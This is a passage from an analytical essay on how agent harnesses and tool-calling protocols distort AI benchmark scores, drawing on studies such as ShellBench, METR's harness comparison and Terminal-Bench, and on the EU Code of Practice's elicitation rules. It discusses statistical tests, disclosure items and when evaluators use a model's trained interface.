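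| o3, medium reasoning | 46% | 0% |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that general-purpose harnesses trade accuracy for the ability to work on many benchmarks. That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for the differences between models. The Claude models lost between 8 and 30 points, while OpenAI's lost between 34 and 48. A model that solves 23 of 50 tasks in one harness and none in another has very likely run into a fault or a severe mismatch. Kapoor and colleagues report elsewhere that several harnesses broke when OpenAI stopped accepting the `stop` setting for o3 and o4-mini, but they don't connect this with these scores, and it would not explain GPT-4.1's scores. The cause remains unknown because their log review covered other benchmarks and only the specialised harnesses.

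Evaluators can also detect a problem by comparing new scores with their own older ones. Epoch AI, a research group, upgraded its setup for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and reports that models then performed significantly better, so the old setup had understated their abilities. Epoch AI changed the harness, the computing environment and the token limits together, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

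### Rerunning tasks under the other protocol

The strongest test is to run the same tasks under both protocols. The evaluator should draw the sample from all the tasks, because a sample of only failed tasks exaggerates the benefit of any change. If a model has an even chance of solving each task, it will solve about half of the tasks it failed on a second attempt with the same harness.

Inspect makes this test fairly easy for models on hosts that support both options. Setting `emulate_tools` to true replaces native calls with Inspect's XML text protocol, and `reasoning_history` controls how much earlier reasoning Inspect sends back to the model. Running each protocol with and without earlier reasoning could separate the effect of the protocol from the effect of lost reasoning, provided the model reads the traces it is sent.

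Suppose an evaluator runs 200 tasks once under each protocol, with these invented results:

| | Solved with text | Not solved with text |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with native calls | 102 | 18 |
| Not solved with native calls | 6 | 74 |

The model solves 120 tasks with native calls and 108 with text, so the interface gap is 6 points. The exact McNemar test shows whether chance could easily produce such a gap. It ignores the 176 tasks with the same result under both protocols, since they don't favour either one. If the protocol made no difference, each of the other 24 tasks would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that 24 tosses give a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction:

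~~~
p = 2 × [C(24,0) + C(24,1) + ... + C(24,6)] / 2^24
  = 2 × 190,051 / 16,777,216
  ≈ 0.023
~~~

C(24,k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 24. Chance would produce a split this uneven about once in 44 comparisons, so the result is fairly good evidence of a real gap. The size of the gap is much less certain, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 11 points.

The result is still fragile. If the model solved two of the 18 "native only" tasks in a second text run, with everything else unchanged, the split would be 16 to 6 and the p-value would rise to 0.052. Changes like this between runs are common. On the leaderboard page *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 in SWE-agent differ by 14 points, at 54% and 68%. The page has 33 entries, and 31 of them are based on a single run.

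A single pair of runs also can't rule out an event that affected many tasks at once. An agent that hits a rate limit may fail silently, and the benchmark will count its tasks as wrong. Kapoor and colleagues found that Together AI had replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. If a replacement like that happened between the native run and the text run, an evaluator could mistake its effect for an effect of the protocol. Alternating the protocols over several runs makes this error less likely.

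When an evaluator runs 200 tasks five times under each protocol, the 1,000 runs per protocol can't be treated as independent tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A better method is to calculate the difference in success rate between the protocols for each task and average it over all 200. The evaluator then randomly swaps the protocol labels within tasks, thousands of times, and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

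A near-zero gap between a model's scores in two harnesses does not show that both harnesses are sound. The scores may be equally low because both harnesses drop the model's reasoning or omit a tool it was trained to use.

### What a report has to disclose

UK AISI asks evaluators to publish the results of their integrity checks with their scores. Epoch AI's account of its SWE-bench Verified runs also describes much of the harness. It names the three tools and explains that models call them through tool-calling interfaces. It gives the token limits, the reason for leaving out 16 tasks, and a dated list of changes with version numbers. It also links to logs that contain the full prompt. The written description does not mention whether the harness returns earlier reasoning to the model.

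To judge how well a harness matched a model, a reader needs the following:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, host and dates | A host can change the model or its numerical precision under the same name |
| Harness name and version | A fix to the harness can change what the model receives |
| Action protocol, including any emulation | Declaring tools doesn't guarantee native calling |
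| Interface, and for self-hosted models the chat template and parsers | These decide how messages and calls reach each side |
| Prompts and tool schemas | A reader can compare them with the tools the developer recommends |
| Reasoning effort requested and reasoning tokens used | A model may ignore the setting or interpret it differently |
| Reasoning retention | Its absence leaves no trace in the error counts |
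| Sampling settings and limits on steps, tokens and time | They can differ between protocols without anyone intending it |
| Format failures, retries and how the evaluator scored them | A run counted as a success after a patch is different from an unaided one |
| Number of runs and the result for each task | Other people can then do a paired test |

Even a minor harness release can matter. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists an October 31 fix for a bug that made requests to some Claude models fail with an invalid thinking-block signature when an agent's tools changed. Readers can check many of the other items in public logs, but to check whether reasoning was retained, they need the input sent at each step as well as the conversation.

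## Should evaluators use the interface a model was trained for?

The case for testing a model under its trained interface rests on three premises:

1. The purpose of the evaluation is to show what the model can do.
2. An interface mismatch can hide a material part of that ability.
3. Evaluators know the trained interface and can use it.

If all three premises hold, evaluators should use the trained interface, or at least estimate how much higher the score would be if they did. There are serious objections to each premise, and these apply more to some kinds of test than to others.

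### The case for one common harness

Many leaderboards are meant to compare models, which is easier when every model uses the same harness. The SWE-bench team wants its mini-SWE-agent leaderboard to give an "apples-to-apples" comparison and says it does not tune the setup for higher scores. If each company could bring its own harness, a company with skilled harness engineers could outrank one with a better model.

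In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) turn this practice into a general rule. They argue that a comparison of models should hold everything else fixed, including the prompt structure, the handling of memory and tool calls, the parser and the computing environment. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools. They compare this to testing two wing shapes in the same wind tunnel instead of on different aircraft. Companies could still improve products such as Claude Code, because which product is best and which model is best are separate questions.

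Zhu and colleagues also explain why evaluators shouldn't run every model in one company's product. For a competitor's model, they write, this "measures how well it tolerates a stack designed for someone else's". The same objection applies to a shared text protocol. In *MCPVerse*, the same text rules lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score far more than GPT-5's. A ranking based on those runs would partly reflect how well each model handled the format.

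Another of their analogies is the benchmarking of graphics cards, where they say testers run every card on the same platform with the same driver version. But cards from Nvidia and AMD can't share a driver, so a comparison between the two has to use each company's own driver and keep the rest of the machine the same. An action protocol is more like the driver than like the rest of the machine.

A common harness can use native calls, so evaluators can keep results comparable and still use the interface a model was trained for. SWE-bench kept a single harness for all models when it moved to tool calls in version 2.x. Zhu and colleagues recommend smolagents, an open-source agent library whose tool-calling agent uses native calls where a model supports them and otherwise searches the reply for JSON. The results of models without native support still depend on how strict the parser is, so a leaderboard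 should mark the models that used the JSON search.

Using one harness for every model doesn't guarantee that it works for every model. Zhu and colleagues cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's smolagents-based harness as evidence that their proposal is feasible. This appears to be the general-purpose harness in which o3 solved none of 50 SWE-bench tasks. I doubt we can learn much about o3 from that score, even though the conditions were uniform.

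A shared harness may not stay neutral, either. Terminus 2 can record the exact tokens a company would need for training, and its developers also had reinforcement learning in mind, according to Harbor's official documentation, *Terminus-2*. At least one company, Nvidia, has trained models for it. Greyling's *NVIDIA Nemotron-Terminal* describes a family of small models fine-tuned to reply in the harness's JSON format, which has fields for analysis, a plan, keystrokes and whether the task is complete. In Terminus 2, these models use the interface they were trained for, but a model trained on native calls does not.

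A defender of text protocols could also say that a capable agent should cope with an unfamiliar format. That is reasonable to test, but it requires several unfamiliar formats and a separate score. A single text protocol measures adaptability badly because some models will have been trained on that format and others won't.

### ShellBench's small average effect

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the premise that a mismatched interface hides much of a model's ability. It tested 12 current models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and saved web pages. Each model ran in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 53,100 runs across all models. The average pass rate varied little by harness, from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw. An analysis of variance, which divides the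 differences in scores among their sources, attributed 95.7% of the variation to the model and 0.36% to the harness.

These results provide little evidence about text protocols. Koc and colleagues ran each harness as shipped, with its default tools, and report no text-parsed condition. All five harnesses probably used native calls, so the study would be comparing native harnesses with one another. The harnesses also differed in their prompts, tools and software.

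The 0.36% is also the wrong figure for judging a mismatch, even between native harnesses. It measures whether a harness is better or worse for models in general. A mismatch is a problem between a particular model and a particular harness, so it belongs in the remaining 4.0%, which also contains random variation. The model's share is so large partly because the models' average scores ranged from 19% to 62%. Among the five best models, the model accounted for 65.6% of the variation and the harness for 16.5%, which leaves about 18% for particular pairings and chance. Their pass rates show this clearly:

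| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.0% | 54.6% | 61.1% | 63.7% | 54.1% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7% | 56.0% | 44.6% | 49.4% | 38.1% |

GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi and trailed it by 7.6 in Claude Code. The top three models' average scores across the harnesses were within 1.1 points of one another, so the choice of harness could easily change which model ranked first.

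Some of the low scores seem to come from runs that delivered no work. Koc and colleagues counted runs that failed every criterion of their task, which they treat as runs that left no files. Muse Wonder Full, a model from Meta, had 18.9% of these runs in Claude Code and at most 0.4% in any other harness. Excluding them raises its pass rate in Claude Code from 38.1% to about 47% (38.1 / 0.811), close to its average across all five harnesses. The same calculation raises Gemini 4 Carbon's scores from about 54% to 63% in Pi and 62% in Claude Code, in line with its other results. Runs that left no files could account for most of both models' losses, provided they weren't concentrated on harder tasks. They don't explain the drop for GPT-6.1 Sol, which left no files in only 1.0% of its runs in Claude Code.

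Models did not always do best in their developer's own harness. Claude Fable 5.2 did better in Hermes than in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra did slightly better in Pi than in Codex. Evaluators can apparently give these models a suitable interface without using the developer's product.

### METR's comparison with commercial agents

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found little difference between harnesses on long technical tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR usually measures it with two of its own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes one action at a time and reads the result. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate them, and the harness then executes the highest-rated action.

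METR compared these harnesses with the commercial ones by bootstrapping, which recalculates a result many times on random resamples of the data. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Earlier, less formal tests with other Claude and GPT models had not shown major improvements either.

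METR considered whether it had been unfair to the commercial harnesses. It gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, and the preliminary result barely changed. It read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial harnesses did much worse, and corrected cases where the scoring code had rejected right answers because of spaces or line breaks. It also acknowledged that its versions of the two harnesses had minor flaws, and that GPT-5-Codex might use Codex much better than GPT-5 does.

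METR doesn't say which action protocol its own harnesses used. They run in Inspect, which uses native calls with most hosts that support them, so this was probably another comparison between harnesses that use native calls. If so, it shows that a simple harness can match an elaborate product, but not that a text protocol would do as well.

The transcripts also show that GPT-5 ended many runs in Codex by offering to do further work "if you want", although no user was there to reply. METR suspects that the lack of a user may have made the situation unfamiliar to the model. People usually use Codex interactively, so an automated test in this commercial product still differs from normal use.

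### Terminus-KIRA and everything it changed

The most striking result for native calling comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Merrill, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-Bench*, describe as 89 hard tasks inspired by real work. Terminus-KIRA is a modified version of Terminus 2 that uses native tool calls. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* compiles results from the benchmark's public logs, including these for Claude Opus 4.6:

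| Harness | Score | Input tokens per attempt | Output tokens per attempt | Minutes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 79,400 | 8,400 | 5.3 |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 618,600 | 16,900 | 9.6 |
| Meta-Harness | 76.4% | 755,000 | 15,800 | 6.3 |

With 445 attempts per harness, the 11.8-point gain of Terminus-KIRA over Terminus 2 is too large to be chance variation between runs. But Terminus-KIRA changed more than the protocol. According to *Meta-Harness* (2026), it also has a 30-kilobyte cap on output and a checklist that makes the agent review its work from several perspectives before finishing. The checklist could help with any protocol. The agent also wrote twice as much and took almost twice as long in Terminus-KIRA, so it may simply have done more work. And if native calls let Claude keep its earlier reasoning, part of the gain came from that.

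Improvements unrelated to the protocol can also add points. An automated search produced Meta-Harness by adding about 80 lines to Terminus-KIRA. Before the agent starts, the new code lists the operating system, installed languages, package managers and files, so the model doesn't have to use its first steps to find them. The score rose by another 1.7 points, with gains on seven of the 89 tasks. Replacing only the parser in Terminus 2 with native calls would show how much of Terminus-KIRA's gain came from that change.

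The same model scored 58.0% in Claude Code, 4.9 points below its score in the text-parsed Terminus 2. Faulty tasks may have contributed to the gap. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, many of which had rejected valid solutions. In their own runs, the repairs raised Opus 4.6's score in Claude Code by over 7 points more than the trend across 19 agents would predict. Even so, native calling doesn't guarantee a better score than text-parsed actions.

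### Slower or less capable?

A time limit can make a model seem less capable in a slow harness. Buchanan and colleagues compared Codex with Terminus 2 on the repaired benchmark, using OpenAI's models. At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, and GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points higher. When they allowed up to 32 times as long, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini.

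GPT-5.4 could therefore solve about as many of the tasks in a text-parsed harness, but it needed more time. Buchanan and colleagues didn't establish why. If Terminus 2 discards the model's earlier reasoning, the model may spend time reconstructing it, and differences in tools and prompts could slow it down too. Whether the 20 points count as hidden ability depends on how much time the model will have when it is used. They matter if a customer needs an answer in ten minutes, but an attacker could leave an agent running overnight and lose little by using the text-parsed harness.

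Some models also score about the same across harnesses on some tasks, as DeepSeek-V3.2 does on SWE-bench Verified. I think the evidence supports the claim that a mismatched interface can hide a material part of a model's ability, but not that it usually does. An evaluator can't tell from the average effect whether this is happening to a particular model.

### When the trained interface is unknown or unavailable

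Developers disclose only part of how they train their models, but some evaluators can ask for more. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR says it relied partly on OpenAI's own statements about training pressures, elicitation (the work of getting a model to show its full ability) and what the model can do with its tools. A university team that runs a public leaderboard may have no such contact with developers.

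However, evaluators can avoid the largest errors without knowing a model's full training history. They can do this by using the documented tool interface, passing the model's reasoning back to it as the developer instructs, and offering any tools the developer says it was trained to use. Some undocumented tool or setting might still have raised the score further, so evaluators have reason to describe their setup as the best documented interface rather than claim to have found the model's maximum score.

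If a model without tool calling had no agent training, it has no trained interface, and the evaluator can only choose a clear text protocol and a tolerant parser. If its developer trained it to act through text, as Nvidia did with Nemotron-Terminal, that text format is its trained interface. Using the trained interface therefore doesn't always mean using native calling.

Even a well-documented interface may not work properly on a particular host, as happened with Kimi K2 on vLLM, so evaluators still have to check for lost tool calls and missing reasoning.

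Interfaces also change between releases, which makes it harder to follow progress over time. If an evaluator updates the harness for each new model, a higher score may reflect a better model or a harness that suits it better. If the harness never changes, it may suit newer models less and less well. Zhu and colleagues propose numbering versions of the common setup and advise against comparing scores directly between them, much as SWE-bench already separates its 1.x and 2.x results. Scores within a version would remain comparable, but the record of progress would be interrupted at each new version. Running a few older models under each new version would help link the results.

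### Ranking, deployment and dangerous capabilities

A ranking should above all give no model an avoidable advantage. A common harness with native calls works well for this if every model gets the same prompts, tool functions and limits, and only the call format and the handling of reasoning follow each developer's instructions.

Someone who wants to predict performance after deployment should test the model in the harness that people will use. A company that plans to run GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code should care about the model's 55.4% score there on ShellBench's tasks, even though it scores higher in other harnesses. Likewise, a company whose software parses actions from text and can't be changed should test the model with text parsing. Testing with the interface the model was trained for instead would make the forecast too optimistic.

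The reason to use the trained interface is strongest in tests for dangerous capabilities. Underestimating a model by 8 points in a ranking may lead a customer to buy the wrong product, but the same error in a test of hacking ability may lead the developer to release the model without safeguards it needs. An overestimate can lead to unnecessary restrictions, but that harm is usually smaller and easier to reverse.

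Attackers can also choose their harness, and using the interface a model was trained for is among the easiest improvements they can make. It requires no fine-tuning or clever prompts. A closed model's standard interface already accepts native calls, and commercial agents provide a working harness. UK AISI uses elicitation experiments partly to model what different threat actors could achieve, and its checklist for evaluators covers egregious failures and the proper use of external tools. An evaluator who tests only with a text protocol unfamiliar to the model may be modelling an attacker less capable than an ordinary customer.

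An interval is more useful here than a single score. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and a model solves 46% in a text harness. The evaluator reruns a sample of the tasks with native calls and estimates that they raise the score by 6 points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 11. The model's score with native calls could plausibly be between 47% and 57%. The text result therefore doesn't show that the model is below the 50% threshold, and the evaluator should run the whole test with native calls. The evaluator should estimate the gap on the same kind of task, because a small gap in repairing software doesn't imply a small gap in hacking.

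### What the EU Code of Practice asks

European rules already require some developers to take underestimation seriously. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could harm society on a large scale. It defines elicitation as enhancing a model so that evaluators can accurately measure all the capabilities users could probably attain.

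Companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise the risk of drawing out too little of a model's ability. The code gives examples of suitable methods, including adapting the harness (which it calls scaffolding), the tools and the amount of computation. It also sets two minimum requirements:

- Elicitation must match what the relevant misuse actors could achieve.
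- The test must match the expected use of the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. Developers must consider planned products and, where they know of them, the products in which people use similar models.

An appendix on resources is more relevant to format failures. It says evaluation teams must have enough engineering support to inspect results and fix software bugs or refusals that might artificially lower capability estimates. A harness that discards valid tool calls has such a bug. The code also says teams should get adequate access to the model, including its chains of thought where appropriate, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

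The code doesn't mention action protocols or reasoning retention, and it doesn't require native tool calling. As I read it, a developer could use a text protocol that performed as well as the alternatives, but would struggle to justify one that lowered the score of a model sold with native calls. The code's examples of good practice include rerunning evaluations under different conditions and varying individual parts. Testing a model under both protocols would be a natural way to do this.

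CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says that companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways, and that the Commission will start enforcement on August 2, 2026. The elicitation duties apply only to companies that develop the models, so an academic leaderboard can keep its text protocol. But a developer that cites the leaderboard as evidence of safety would have to show that the test met the code's standard.

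### Reporting two scores

An evaluator who wants both comparability and a fair estimate of ability can report two scores, one from a common protocol and one from the interface that suits the model best. Readers could then see whether a low-ranked model had a large gap between its two scores. The second run needn't be expensive. GPT-5.2 cost roughly $0.50 per task in mini-SWE-agent, and at that rate another run of SWE-bench Verified costs about $250. For agents that use millions of tokens per task, the evaluator may be able to afford only a random sample of the tasks.

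The "best" score needs rules, or it will reward whoever tries the most harnesses. Scores vary by chance, so the highest of several will on average be too high, even if the harnesses are equally good. If the scores vary independently around the same true value with a standard deviation of σ, and follow a normal distribution, the expected excess is:

~~~
best of two harnesses:   0.56 × σ
best of five harnesses:  1.16 × σ
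~~~

In ShellBench, the median standard deviation between repeated attempts was 2.0 points. Picking the best of five equally good harnesses with that much variation would add about 2.3 points to the score, more than twice the 1.1-point difference between the first and third models.

Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the interface before the test, based on the developer's documentation or results on separate practice tasks. They should also keep additions such as checklists and environment summaries the same in both runs, or the difference in scores will include the benefit of a better harness. For dangerous capabilities, it makes sense to try more than one interface and take the highest result seriously, because an attacker can also try several and use the best one. Repeating the test with the highest-scoring interface will show whether the result can be reproduced.

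I would rank models by the common score and use native calls for it wherever a model supports them. Ranking models by their best scores would largely compare how well their harnesses were engineered. During a change of protocol, a second column of text-parsed scores is useful for comparing new results with old ones. If the common score already uses the documented interface, the common and best scores will often be the same, and the evaluator can do a second run only for models whose logs show lost reasoning or missing calls, or whose score is unusually low.
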